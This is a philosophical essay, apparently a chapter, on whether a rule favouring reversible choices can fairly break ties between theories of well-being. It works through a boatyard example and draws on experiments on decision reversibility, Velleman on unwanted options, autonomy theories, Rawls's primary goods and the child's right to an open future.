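In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student took 12 pictures of university life, made large prints of two, and had to give one print away. The experimenter told some students that their choice was final because the print was about to go to England. She told the others that the print would stay in her office for a few days and that they could still swap.

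The students rated how much they preferred one print to the other before they chose, and again about three days later. Those who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could (*F*(1, 22) = 5.68, *p* = .03, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if being able to swap made no difference). Gilbert and Ebert analyzed 25 students, leaving out the only one who asked to swap. Another 30 students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Nearly a week after the chance to swap had passed, the gap between the first two groups remained, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .06).

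In a second study, Gilbert and Ebert ruled out the possibility that students who knew their choice was final had chosen more carefully. Students ranked nine art posters and then chose to take home a copy of either their third or their fourth favourite. The experimenter waited until they had chosen before telling them whether they could exchange it during the next month. The students ranked the posters again 15 minutes later. The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places among the 14 students who could not exchange it and fell by an average of 0.07 places among the 15 who could (*F*(1, 27) = 4.29, *p* = .05). Again, students who only made predictions expected no difference.

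In the last study, 89 students read descriptions of both versions of the poster experiment and said which they would rather take part in. Of these, 66.3% preferred the version that let them exchange the poster, although people in that version had been less pleased with the poster they took home.

### Why an open choice might please people less

Gilbert and Ebert attribute their results to a "psychological immune system", their name for the ways people come to see their situation in a better light. They argue that people first try to change what they dislike, and look for its good points only when they can't. For example, someone bored by a spouse remembers the spouse's kind heart instead of finding another partner, as they would after a boring blind date.

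Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster found in *Keeping one's options open* (2011) that ideas related to a decision came to mind more easily while people could still change it. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory to spare for other tasks and felt more regret. *Reversible decisions* (2013), which they wrote with van der Pligt, reported three more studies. After a final decision, people thought more readily of the good points of what they had chosen and the bad points of what they had rejected. After a reversible decision, the opposite tended to happen.

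This may not explain the photography result. Gilbert and Ebert asked their students how much they had thought about the prints, and the two groups gave almost the same answer. However, people may not notice such thoughts, and the later experiments used less direct measures.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, asked 130 graduate students to imagine hiring a manager. The students read three real CVs, picked a candidate and rated their satisfaction with the choice. Half of them knew that they could change their minds before the end of the session. When the students rated their satisfaction again, it had fallen in that group and risen in the group whose choice was final, though only three students had switched candidates. Those who could switch also thought more about how much better another candidate might have been, and more of them expected to regret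 their choice. Li and colleagues conclude that these thoughts and the expected regret partly explain the drop in satisfaction. But they measured the thoughts instead of controlling them, so dissatisfaction might equally have prompted the thoughts. They had also told the students who could switch that the decision was only preliminary. One of the two satisfaction questions asked how confident the students were that the candidate could do the job, and students who have not finished deciding will naturally be less confident.

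The 2013 findings also suggest that the trustee would get a distorted correction signal whether or not the choice stayed open. If Ada knows that she can still sell the yard, she may notice its leaking roof more than its view of the river, and imagine retirement at its best. She would then be more likely to say "sell" whichever theory was true, so *q* and *f* would both rise. A final decision would push her opinion the other way.

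### How good is the evidence?

In 2015, the psychologist Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment after giving students a questionnaire about how they make decisions. *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that students who settle for a good enough option were more satisfied when their choice was final, while those who search for the best possible option, whom psychologists call maximizers, were happier when they could change it. Bullens and van Harreveld therefore overstated the evidence when they wrote in their 2016 review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, that research had "unequivocally" shown reversible decisions to be less satisfying. A hedonist should not assume that keeping a choice open always makes a life worse, and Ada's trustee would need to know whether Ada is a maximizer.

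The original samples were also small, with 12 to 15 people in each group, and groups of that size can easily produce *p*-values of .03 and .05 by luck. In the poster study, 12 of the 29 students whose feelings were measured had taken home the poster they had just ranked lower, which suggests that many of them hardly cared which one they got. Neither experiment appears to have had a preregistered replication, a repeat in which the researchers commit to a method and an analysis before collecting data. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large preregistered experiment on a neighbouring question, whether merely choosing something changes how much people like it, but this leaves open whether the chance to change one's mind makes a difference.

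Even if the effect is real, nobody in these studies risked more than a poster or a photograph. The first experiment measured how much students preferred one print to another, and the second measured the rank of a poster, but neither measured how happy the students were overall. Gilbert and Ebert warn that when people know little about their options and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a home, a job or a marriage partner, they might well end up happier if they can change course.

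This warning supports the tiebreaker only if Ada's trustee may be wrong about what the year will be like. If the trustee knows what it will be like and is unsure only which theory of well-being is true, there is no nasty surprise to guard against.

### Does wanting an open choice make it good?

Suppose the effect does extend to decisions like Ada's. A hedonist must then count openness as a drawback. People who are stuck with a poster talk themselves into liking it, but to a hedonist, pleasure that comes from rationalisation is still pleasure. On a desire theory, openness might be a benefit, because most of Gilbert and Ebert's students wanted it. The two theories would then disagree about the feature that was meant to break the tie between them.

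But a desire theorist needs to know why the students wanted the chance to exchange their posters. Desire theories usually count only what people want for its own sake, and the students may have wanted the chance only so that they would end up with a poster they liked. In that case the chance itself was not good for them. They also didn't know that it might make them less fond of the poster. An informed-desire theory counts what they would have wanted if they had known, and some of them would presumably have preferred to make a final choice.

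Shin and Ariely's *Keeping Doors Open* (2004) gives further reason to doubt that the wish to keep options open is well informed. They designed a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a few cents. Players had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one up. In one version, a door shrank with each click the player made elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks unless the player went back and clicked on it.

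In the first experiment, 157 people played with 100 clicks each. They changed rooms an average of 16.70 times when neglected doors could vanish, compared with 7.47 times when the doors stayed put. Staying in one room would have earned the most on average, and players gave up 14% of those earnings when doors could vanish and 8% when they couldn't. Some of the extra switching may have been sensible exploration, since the players did not yet know what each room paid. But in a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that all three rooms paid the same on average, and the threat of losing a door still made them switch rooms more.

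The last experiment is the most relevant to reversibility. Shin and Ariely allowed some players to bring back a vanished door at no charge, so losing it did not reduce what they could do later. These players still changed rooms 10.38 times on average, much closer to the 12.76 of players who lost doors permanently than to the 6.06 of players whose doors never vanished. A desire for flexibility should not have made them worry about doors they could restore, and Shin and Ariely conclude that the players mainly disliked seeing an option disappear. With 91 people divided among five versions of the game, this is weak evidence about how people plan their lives. Still, a player who fully understood that she could restore the door for free would have had no reason to give up earnings to protect it.

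An informed-desire theory would therefore discount some, but not all, of the ordinary wish to keep options open. Ada might know about all of these experiments and still want the decision about the yard to stay open, even if that left her with less peace of mind. If she wanted this for its own sake, openness would be good for her according to an informed-desire theory but bad for her according to hedonism.

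### Goods that need commitment

Keeping a choice open may also make a life worse according to objective-list theories. Most of these lists include pleasure, so they count any pleasure people lose by keeping a choice open, as hedonists do. Many also include a good marriage or a vocation, which people may not be able to have while they are still deciding whether to leave.

Sometimes this is only because an undecided person divides her effort. Shin and Ariely describe a student who can't choose between poetry and computer programming, takes courses in both, and becomes competent at both but expert in neither. If Ada spends her evenings reading about cottages by the sea, the boat will take longer and she may build it less well. Such losses matter on every theory, because the student also misses the pleasures of mastery and may not get what she wanted. They also don't depend on whether the choice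 is reversible, since Ada could work wholeheartedly on the boat while still holding the buyer's offer.

Other people's plans are harder to protect. A young man may decide against a four-year apprenticeship at a yard that might close next spring, and a customer may order a boat elsewhere. Ada cannot solve this by privately resolving to stay, because they need some assurance that she will be there. She can best give it by turning down the offer for good. Similarly, a husband deciding whether to move abroad for his wife's career may reasonably want more from her than a promise to reconsider the marriage in a year.

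Being bound is also part of some goods. The lifelong dedication that Agnes seeks in her permanent vows may be one of them. If an objective list includes that dedication, then temporary vows provide none of it, rather than a smaller amount.

Marriage seems to be like this, yet people in countries with easy divorce still have good marriages. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers, who noted that satisfaction with marriage in America had fallen for 25 years, even though divorce should have removed the unhappiest couples from the figures. He suggested that the acceptance of divorce had made marriage feel changeable. But much else about marriage changed over the same years, so we can't tell from the figures whether he was right. Couples who know they could divorce don't usually keep reconsidering whether they should. Partners may need to treat the question as closed for a marriage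 to go well, even though the law allows divorce.

The tiebreaker leaves Ada a way out, but it also requires her or her trustee to treat the question as open, because its whole justification is that one of them will look at the decision again after learning more. The original tally of theories valued keeping the yard as though the choice were final, with an apprentice in the workshop and orders for next year. A trustee who follows the rule instead gives Ada a year at a yard that is under review. If the yard's value comes largely from commitment, that first year may be worth less than it was in the tally, according to the theories that favoured keeping the yard. Keeping the choice open would then make the yard less valuable on the informed-desire theory or the objective list, even though the rule apparently selected the option they supported.

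### When having an option does harm

The experiments concern options that people are glad to have. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that options can also harm people who do not want them. He is discussing whether patients should have a right to euthanasia. He assumes for the sake of argument that no patient would choose wrongly, so those better off without euthanasia would decline it, but he argues that having the option could still harm them.

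Velleman draws his reply from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who made the argument about Margo). A union leader whose members have ruled out a pay cut is in a stronger position than one who is free to accept it, because the employer won't bother to press him. A night cashier is in less danger if he can't open the safe. If he can, robbers have a reason to threaten him, and even if handing over the money is then his best choice, he is worse off than if he had never had the choice.

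*Against the Right to Die* also gives a gentler example. Someone who is invited to dinner can go or decline, but she can no longer be absent without declining. She may prefer going to declining and still wish that nobody had invited her. Velleman thinks that a patient offered euthanasia could similarly no longer stay alive by default. Friends and relatives would see him as choosing to live, and might expect him to justify the choice. If he depended on their company and feared losing their respect, he might then have good reason to die, although he would have been best off without the offer.

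This does not refute the proof that a larger set of options is at least as good as a smaller one, because the proof assumes that the larger set contains every option in the smaller one. In Velleman's cases it doesn't. The invitation replaces the option of being absent without having been asked with the option of being absent after declining. Before relying on the proof, the trustee has to check that keeping the yard when she has an offer for it is the same option as keeping it when she has none.

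Keeping the choice open may make Ada's life worse. Before the buyer appeared, she worked at the yard because it was hers. Now her sister can ask why she is still hauling timber at her age when she could have stopped in the spring, and Ada may feel that she owes her an answer. The buyer's offer created this pressure, but the tiebreaker in favor of reversible choices extends it for a year, whereas selling or firmly refusing would end it.

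Velleman observes that such problems often come from being seen to have an option. The trustee could therefore spare Ada much of this trouble by not telling her that the offer still stands. But the trustee could not then ask Ada at the end of the year whether to accept it without revealing what she had hidden. And if Ada wants to know what her situation is, the secrecy frustrates that desire even if she never finds out.

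The patient in Velleman's cases is miserable, he loses the standing he wants to keep, and his friendships suffer. This harm counts under all three kinds of theory, unlike the fondness that people develop for a final choice, which is especially a matter of pleasure. The harm is therefore a reason to doubt the tiebreaker, but not a reason to think that the tiebreaker favours one kind of theory.

Other people find such options comforting. *An Institutional Right to Die* answers Velleman with the case of Brittany Maynard, who had untreatable brain cancer and planned to end her life under Oregon's assisted-dying law. She wrote that having the choice had given her "a sense of peace" when she would otherwise have been full of fear. According to a BMJ blog post, the option is good even for people who don't want to use it. If Ada sleeps better because she knows she could leave the yard, then openness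 is good for her under hedonism too.

### The boatyard with a cost of openness

The two-year calculation can include all this. Let *c* be the amount of pleasure that Ada loses because the decision stays open, measured on the scale on which a year of the option that hedonism favours is worth 5. Suppose first that only hedonism counts this loss. If hedonism is true, keeping the yard for a year and then following the correction signal is worth 5*q* − *c*. If the desire theory is true, it is worth 10 − 5*f*, as before. With a credence of one half in each theory, the expected value is

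0.5 × (5*q* − *c*) + 0.5 × (10 − 5*f*) = 5 + 2.5(*q* − *f*) − 0.5*c*.

Either final choice is worth 5, so waiting gains nothing when 0.5*c* equals 2.5(*q* − *f*), which means that

*c* = 5(*q* − *f*).

If *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, the gain disappears when *c* reaches 3. Retiring a year earlier is worth 5 if hedonism is true, so a loss of 3 is as bad for Ada as working another 31 weeks. The table gives the figures for other signals.

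| *q* | *f* | Gain from waiting if openness costs nothing | Value of *c* at which the gain disappears | The same cost in weeks of work instead of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

If the signal is good, the trustee should keep waiting unless the openness makes Ada very unhappy. But philosophical argument is the only signal that addresses theoretical error, and it is a poor one. In the last row, which uses the figures suggested earlier for philosophical argument, the case for waiting fails if a year of uncertainty is as unpleasant as two extra weeks at work, and a few bad nights each month might be enough to make it so.

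The trustee does better if she will learn during the year how much pleasanter retirement would be. In the example where a year of retirement was better by either 8 or 2, waiting had an option value of 0.75, so it would take a loss of 1.5, or about 16 weeks, to cancel it. None of the experiments gives a comparable figure. For example, a poster's rise of 0.71 places can't be converted into weeks of work.

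As with the original option value, the loss that would cancel the gain doesn't depend on the trustee's exact confidence in hedonism, as long as the theories are evenly balanced. That loss is a fraction, *q* − *f*, of what a year of retirement is worth on hedonism.

The total is also the same whichever option is reversible. If *c* is 2 and the signal is the good one, keeping the yard for a year is worth 2 if hedonism is true and 9 if the desire theory is true. If Ada instead sells with a right to buy the yard back, the figures are 7 and 4. Both plans average 5.5, and in both the whole deduction is taken from the hedonist figure.

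The calculation changes if other theories also count openness. If both theories in the calculation count the same loss, as they might with the pressure from Ada's sister, the trustee subtracts all of *c* instead of half, and the gain disappears when *c* reaches 1.5 instead of 3. If the desire theory is now the only one that counts a loss, because Ada wants a settled life as a boatbuilder, the gain again disappears at 3.

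And if Ada wants the decision to remain open for its own sake, the desire theory counts a benefit. Call it *b*. The expected value becomes

5 + 2.5(*q* − *f*) + 0.5(*b* − *c*).

When the signal is almost useless, the answer depends on whether *b* is larger than *c*. The trustee must then compare a fulfilled desire with a lost pleasure, which is the kind of comparison that led to the tie. On the looser reading of an even balance, she has already found that she can't make that kind of comparison.

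A hedonist can accept these calculations, since they include what Ada loses by keeping her choice open, but the tiebreaker leaves that loss out. It selects the reversible option in every tie, whether having a way out would soothe Ada or keep her awake. That may do no harm to people like Shiner's maximizers, but for someone who needs a matter settled before she can enjoy it, the rule omits a loss that a hedonist would count in full.

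## Does the rule favour theories that value autonomy?

Someone could accept all these drawbacks of keeping a choice open and still think that Ada is better off with a decision ahead of her, simply because the decision would be her own. A hedonist can't give that reason, and a desire theorist can give it only if Ada wants the decision to be hers. Theories that count autonomy as a good in itself can give it whether or not she does. If the tiebreaker appeals to people mainly for this reason, it is biased towards those theories, although the bias is not quite the one originally alleged.

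### Two reasons to want a choice

A person may want options as a means to whatever is good for her, or because she thinks choosing for herself is good in itself. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, separates the two when listing reasons for a state to stay neutral about its citizens' values. One reason is that the state may be wrong about what is valuable. Another is autonomy, the idea that acting on one's own judgements is an essential part of a flourishing life. A hedonist can accept that trustees make mistakes without accepting that self-direction is part of Ada's good.

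Two changes to the boatyard case show the difference. If the trustee will decide alone next year, keeping the yard may still protect Ada from the trustee's mistakes, but it adds nothing to her autonomy, because the later choice won't be hers. If Ada will decide instead, but neither of them will learn anything relevant before then, fallibility gives no reason to wait. Anyone who still thinks the open choice is better for her, whether or not she wants it, must value choosing for its own sake.

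In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter compares freedom with money, which people value partly because it will help them get whatever they turn out to want. Since people don't know which options will matter to them, freedom has what he calls non-specific value, meaning value that does not depend on the worth of any particular option. In Carter and Costella's interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he adds that we should therefore measure people's freedom without judging how good their options are.

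A hedonist could accept the argument from ignorance by holding that freedom helps people get pleasure. But ignorance gives more reason to keep some options than others. In Garnett's example, someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, but might be wrong, is better insured if she can also take the train than if she can also take a red car. The tiebreaker provides the useful kind of insurance, because when the trustee keeps the yard, she preserves the option of retirement, which is what Ada should have if hedonism is true. A second buyer offering the same price would give Ada another option but almost no extra protection.

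### Is choosing good in itself?

Velleman's argument that unwanted options can do harm drew on Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, republished as a book chapter in 1988), which questioned the value of extra choices. Finding out about options takes time and effort, and having a choice makes people responsible for the result. Once parents can test for a serious condition during pregnancy, for example, having a child with that condition becomes something they decided, and other people may hold them to account for it. Dworkin also doubted that having more choices is good for its own sake. He thought that what matters in itself is that others recognise a person as capable of directing her own life. Ada could have that recognition whether she sold the yard or kept it.

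Thomas Hurka gave a more favourable account in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). He values autonomy as a form of agency, which he understands as making a difference to the world. Someone who picks one of ten options determines both that she does that thing and that she does not do the other nine. Someone with only one option may do the same thing, but she has not turned anything down and so has determined less about her life. On this account, Ada exercises as much agency by selling the yard as by keeping it, as long as the decision is hers. Keeping it has the advantage of letting her decide again next year.

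Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, tests this kind of view by comparing two contented communists in the 1970s. Rose lives in New York, where she could have believed anything, while Vasilij lives in Moscow, where the regime allows only the beliefs he already holds. Many people think Rose has the better life, even though both do what they want, which suggests that freedom adds value of its own. But Pellegrino argues that if it does, a large enough set of worthless options would be better than a small set containing something worthwhile. He proposes instead that freedom has no value in itself but allows other things to have value. On this view, a violinist who chose music may have a better life than a more gifted pianist whose family sat him at a piano before he could understand what it was. Both have better lives than a man who freely drifts from one failure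 to the next.

The tiebreaker avoids Pellegrino's objection because it never gives up a worthwhile option for many worthless ones. It applies only when the theories already balance, so even a very small value for freedom would settle the choice. But even that small value is disputed. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they cannot all be true.

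### Counting Ada's freedom twice

A theory that lists autonomy as a good can influence the decision twice, first in the tally that produces the tie and then in the rule that breaks it. Suppose the trustee is 50% confident in hedonism and 50% confident in an objective list theory that counts achievement and autonomy as goods. If hedonism is true, selling is better for Ada by 5 over the coming year. If the objective list theory is true, keeping the yard is better by 5, with 3 for her work on the boat and 2 for still being free to choose. The table shows each figure multiplied by one half.

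| What the trustee counts | Contribution to the case for keeping the yard |
|---|---|
| Easier days in retirement | −2.5 |
| Work on the boat | +1.5 |
| Ada's freedom to choose again | +1 |
| Total | 0 |

The trustee concludes that the theories are evenly balanced and turns to the tiebreaker. If she then keeps the yard because she might learn something during the year, she is adding a new consideration. But if she keeps it because it is better for Ada to have a choice, she is counting Ada's freedom twice, since she already counted it in the tally. The tally was supposed to treat both options as final, so it should have left out Ada's freedom to choose again. Selling would then have led by 1 instead of tying.

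The mistake is easy to make because the goods are hard to separate. When the trustee asks herself what is good about life at the yard, she may think of the boat, Ada's answering to nobody, and Ada's being able to stop whenever she likes. She can check by asking how highly the yard would rate on the list if Ada could never sell it. She could also count Ada's freedom twice without listing autonomy. If Pellegrino is right that freedom makes other achievements more valuable, the figure for the boat may already include part of the value of Ada's freedom.

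When the trustee counts everything once, selling leads by 1 before Ada's freedom is included. Ada's freedom makes up that difference, so the choice depends only on the value of learning. If she expects to learn only from philosophical argument, that value is probably tiny. A trustee who still felt strongly that Ada should keep the yard would probably be counting her freedom twice.

The tally should treat both options as final, which prevents double counting but removes only part of the advantage for theories that value autonomy. If the options then truly tie, an autonomy theorist always has a reason to like the rule, because it leaves a choice open. A hedonist has a reason to like it only when someone will learn something or when an open choice is pleasant in itself.

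### When autonomy favours closing an option

However, theories that value autonomy do not always favour the reversible option. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall treats autonomy as a part of well-being that is realised over a whole life or much of it, and agrees that it requires options. A man who has fallen into a pit cannot live on his own terms, even if nobody pushed him. But people also direct their lives by making binding commitments, such as marrying, so their options have to include some that close off others.

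Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life. On the first, a person has to keep making her own decisions. On the second, it is enough that she freely chose her life, even if it leaves her few decisions to make. Wall adopts the first idea, but adds that it must allow commitments that leave people enough freedom afterwards. Agnes's permanent vows are a hard case for this view, because obeying a superior would take many decisions away from her. If freely choosing a life is enough, autonomy is a reason for her to take the vows. The tiebreaker favours leaving the order whichever idea is right.

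Wall also describes "enticing" options, which tend to draw people away from plans they would stand by in a calmer moment. The buyer's offer may be one. If Ada has decided to finish the boat but knows she might sell on a bad day in February, refusing the offer for good could give her more control over her life than leaving it open.

The rule also conflicts with autonomy over who should settle a tie. Wall borrows Robert Nozick's idea that some goods have no single correct ranking, and that people express their individuality in how they combine them. If no ranking is correct, an autonomy theorist may think that Ada's own choice matters most in the very cases where the tiebreaker would apply. If Ada chose to sell, an adviser who told her to keep the yard because that option was reversible would be protecting her future choices at the expense of her present one.

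### Goods for any plan of life

The dispute over John Rawls's "primary goods" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) has the same form as the dispute about the tiebreaker. Primary goods include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls held that people have reason to want more of them whatever else they want, so people in the original position could seek them without knowing their own idea of a good life. Carter and Costella's interview describes this argument as relying on only a "thin" theory of the good.

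Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz replied in separate papers in 1973. Nagel argued that primary goods are not equally useful for every idea of a good life. They help people carry out individual plans, but are less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, or only where everyone works together towards shared ideals. Schwartz imagined a socialist who finds fulfilment in his work and believes more than a modest amount of wealth would make his life worse, so more money would not help him achieve anything he values.

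Rawls answered people like Schwartz's socialist by saying that nobody has to use the goods they receive. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) explains why Gerald Dworkin found this answer unconvincing for liberties. A person who never uses a liberty may still object to it, because everyone else receives it too. Dworkin's objection matters less for the tiebreaker, which keeps a choice open for Ada and not for a whole society, though her sister may still ask why she hasn't used it.

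The complaint that a resource can serve some ends better than others also applies here. In the two-year calculation with a fairly reliable signal, being able to sell after a year at the yard raised Ada's total from 0 to 4 if hedonism is true and lowered it from 10 to 9 if the desire theory is true. Surprisingly, then, the second choice helps hedonism, the theory that the first year's choice went against. If Ada instead sells with a right to buy the yard back, the second choice helps the desire theory.

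The second choice, then, does not consistently favour either hedonism or an ordinary desire theory. But an autonomy theory gives the open choice extra value in both versions, whichever theory favoured the option chosen in the first year. This is the closest parallel to Nagel's objection.

But much more depended on Rawls's list than depends on the tiebreaker. Primary goods determined who counted as worst off, and therefore whose position institutions should improve. Someone whose way of life the list served badly could be at a disadvantage in every part of her life. The tiebreaker applies only after the rival theories have ranked the options by their own standards and the result is a tie. If the socialist's theory of well-being strongly opposed an option, there would usually be no tie.

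### The child's open future

The second dispute began with *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Old Order Amish parents to keep their children out of secular schools despite a state law that required attendance. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed with the decision because he thought the parents were severely limiting the lives and careers their children could choose. In 1980 he argued that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have rights to choose their religion and work, and Feinberg thought others must hold these rights in trust for children until the children are old enough to use them. He compared narrowing a child's choices in advance to cutting off a baby's legs before it could walk.

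Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), replies that the comparison proves too little. Cutting off the legs violates a right the baby already has over its own body, and it removes the ability to walk instead of ruling out particular walks. Feinberg also wrote that children should grow up "with as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Millum thinks this standard would forbid too much. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter for free. Graeme refuses, so she can never join, but few people would think he had violated her rights.

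Most philosophers who cite Feinberg therefore settle for a weaker claim. Claudia Mills (2003), in *The child's right to an open future?*, argues that parents cannot keep every future open, since encouraging one way of life makes others less likely, and that a childhood spent sampling many activities may lack the depth of immersion in one. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, defends a duty to provide a range of "feasible and valuable options" and to teach children to reflect critically. Millum finds these modest claims plausible but objects that the right itself offers no way to decide which options are valuable. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, goes further and argues that children's interests and other, less controversial rights can justify every sound claim that people base on the right to an open future.

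In *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, Ebels-Duggan explains why the choice of options can't be neutral. Good parents try to raise children who could not seriously consider ignoring other people's interests, and nobody complains that this closes off a future of complete selfishness. Parents leave open the questions they are unsure about or regard as matters of taste, and their judgment of which questions these are is part of their wider outlook. Amish parents don't think they are depriving their children of anything valuable, so Ebels-Duggan argues that people who object to their methods really object to their beliefs.

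*Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) argues that the options within a traditional community are not a subset of those in the wider society, so a secular education would not simply add to the options an Amish child already has. A woman who grows up in Chicago may move to an Amish farm at thirty, but she can't have the life of someone who has shared the community's work and worship since childhood. Each upbringing closes off options that the other leaves open, so the proof that a larger set is at least as good as a smaller one does not apply.

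This objection does affect the tiebreaker, because an option available later may not be the same one a person turned down. Agnes can take her vows at fifty, but she cannot have a life in which she took them at thirty. An adviser who calls waiting the reversible choice has already discounted part of what makes the vows good for her.

Much of the rest does not apply to Ada's trustee. Feinberg needed a way to decide which of countless possible futures parents should protect, and his critics showed that this required a view about what is valuable. The trustee has only two options, and each already has the support of at least one theory. She doesn't need to decide whether retirement is worth keeping available, because hedonism's support for it is part of why there is a tie.

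The trustee also need not be like the Amish parents, who are confident of their way of life. Feinberg's right would limit what they could do despite that confidence, whereas the tiebreaker does not constrain a trustee who is sure that hedonism is true. Ebels-Duggan even allows that parents will want to leave options open on questions they are unsure about. This reason for openness comes from their own doubts and does not depend on valuing autonomy.

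Millum's criticism of the argument from respect is more damaging. If Amitabh lends Bailu a pen today, it does not matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now. Likewise, if Ada, clear-headed and fully informed, says today that she wants to sell the yard, respect for her autonomy gives her trustee no reason to keep it so that she can decide later. To justify keeping it, the trustee would need to appeal to Ada's good, which again raises the question of which theory of well-being is true.

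### Useful for many ends

The best defence of the tiebreaker against these objections is that a resource can have a neutral justification without serving every end equally well. A nun who has taken a vow of poverty has less use for money than an art collector does, but she can agree that it would pay for repairs to the convent roof. Similarly, a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist can each see why someone unsure which of them is right would want to be able to choose again, even if they don't expect the same benefit from it. Unequal benefits may show that the rule isn't neutral in effect, but they don't show that anyone had to assume a rival's theory to justify it.

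Charles Larmore, whom Garnett quotes, calls this sort of defence "a neutral justification of neutrality". Garnett points out that some reasons for neutrality may provide one and others may not. Fallibility can provide one here, because every theorist can admit that people make mistakes about well-being, but autonomy cannot, at least when the claim is that autonomy is good for people.

The defence also depends on which theories are being considered. Carter and Costella discuss the distinction between value-free and value-neutral concepts. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no evaluative terms, and value-neutral towards a set of ethical positions if it does not imply that any of them is better than the others. A concept can therefore be neutral towards one set but not towards a larger one. "Reversible", defined as leaving a second choice, is value-free. But a rule that always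 prefers reversible options is not neutral towards a theory on which being bound is good for people, just as Rawls's list was not neutral towards Schwartz's socialist.

The defence covers only ties in which the chooser may learn something that matters, but the rule also applies when nobody expects to learn anything. In those ties, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer the yard unless having the choice open itself made Ada happier, while a theorist whose list of goods includes autonomy would still want Ada to keep the choice open.

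## Can the rule be repaired, or should something else break the tie?

The tiebreaker is hardest to defend when nobody expects to learn anything. Ada's trustee could restrict it to cases where waiting brings new facts, or settle ties another way. Either approach has to work in both the original case and the mirror case, where Ada can sell the yard and buy it back next year.

### Waiting only for facts

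A restricted rule would favour the reversible option only when the trustee can name a fact she might learn by waiting that would change her choice. Suppose she doesn't know whether the hull of Ada's boat is rotten. If it is, nobody can finish the boat, and the main reason for keeping the yard under the desire theory and the objective list disappears. If the hull is sound, the case for keeping the yard is stronger than when she had to allow for rot. Either finding would break the tie, and a surveyor can inspect the hull within a month, so the trustee should keep the yard for a month, not a year. In the mirror case, she should sell the yard, send the surveyor, and buy it back if the hull is sound.

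The restricted rule has neutrality of justification, since it relies only on the value of information. It also comes close to neutrality of application, because an "error" is now a false prediction, which anyone can check. But a hedonist will want to know how tired the work makes Ada, and a desire theorist will want to know what she would choose if she understood both lives. A trustee who investigated only one of these questions would bring the bias back.

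The restriction also excludes most of the cases the rule was meant for. If the hull is sound and the theories are still evenly balanced, the trustee has no more guidance than before. Agnes's adviser could no longer tell her to leave the order merely because she could come back. That is an improvement, but the adviser would have no other advice to give her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on her uncertainty about facts but not on her uncertainty about basic moral principles. Weatherson argues that people who change what they do because of moral doubt care about rightness as such instead of the things that make acts right. The parallel view about well-being is that if hedonism is true, the trustee ought to sell the yard however unsure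 she is about hedonism. This view would explain why factual errors deserve their own rule, but it doesn't help the trustee, who has to decide what to do about the yard without knowing which theory is true.

### Counting openness once

The trustee could instead drop the tiebreaker and compare whole plans. "Keep the yard for a year, then follow the signal" becomes a third option, besides selling the yard or keeping it for good. She works out what that plan is worth on each theory, including any sleepless nights it causes and any value in having the choice, then picks the plan with the highest expected value.

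With the good signal from the two-year calculation, waiting is worth 6.5 in both versions of the case and either final choice is worth 5, so she waits. If she can learn only from philosophical argument, even a small loss of pleasure from leaving the decision open makes waiting the worst plan. But selling and keeping for good are still worth 5 each, so they remain tied.

This method doesn't use the word "reversible", so nobody can apply it in a biased way. It also deals with theories on which having a choice is good in itself. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, show why such theories need special care. They imagine two professors choosing the winner of a prize. One names student A. The other wants A, B and C to share it for their group work, and would rather give no prize than give it to only one of them. If the professors may only submit lists of names, A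 wins because A is on both lists, although the second professor thinks this is the wrong result. Barry and Tomlin argue that most methods for handling moral uncertainty make the same mistake, because they score options one at a time and miss what some theories imply about the range of options.

Barry and Tomlin propose scoring sets of options. In their example, a person has 40% confidence in a theory on which A is permissible, B is a minor wrong (−1) and C is a serious one (−20). She has 60% confidence in a theory on which all three are permissible, but it is objectionable to leave her too little choice. On the second theory, allowing her only A scores −10, allowing A or B scores −2, and allowing all three scores 0. For the first theory, they average the scores of the options in each set, since she can choose only one of them.

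| Set of options | First theory (40%) | Second theory (60%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A or B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B or C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The best set is A or B, which neither theory recommends. A method based only on minimizing the chance of being wrong would have required A.

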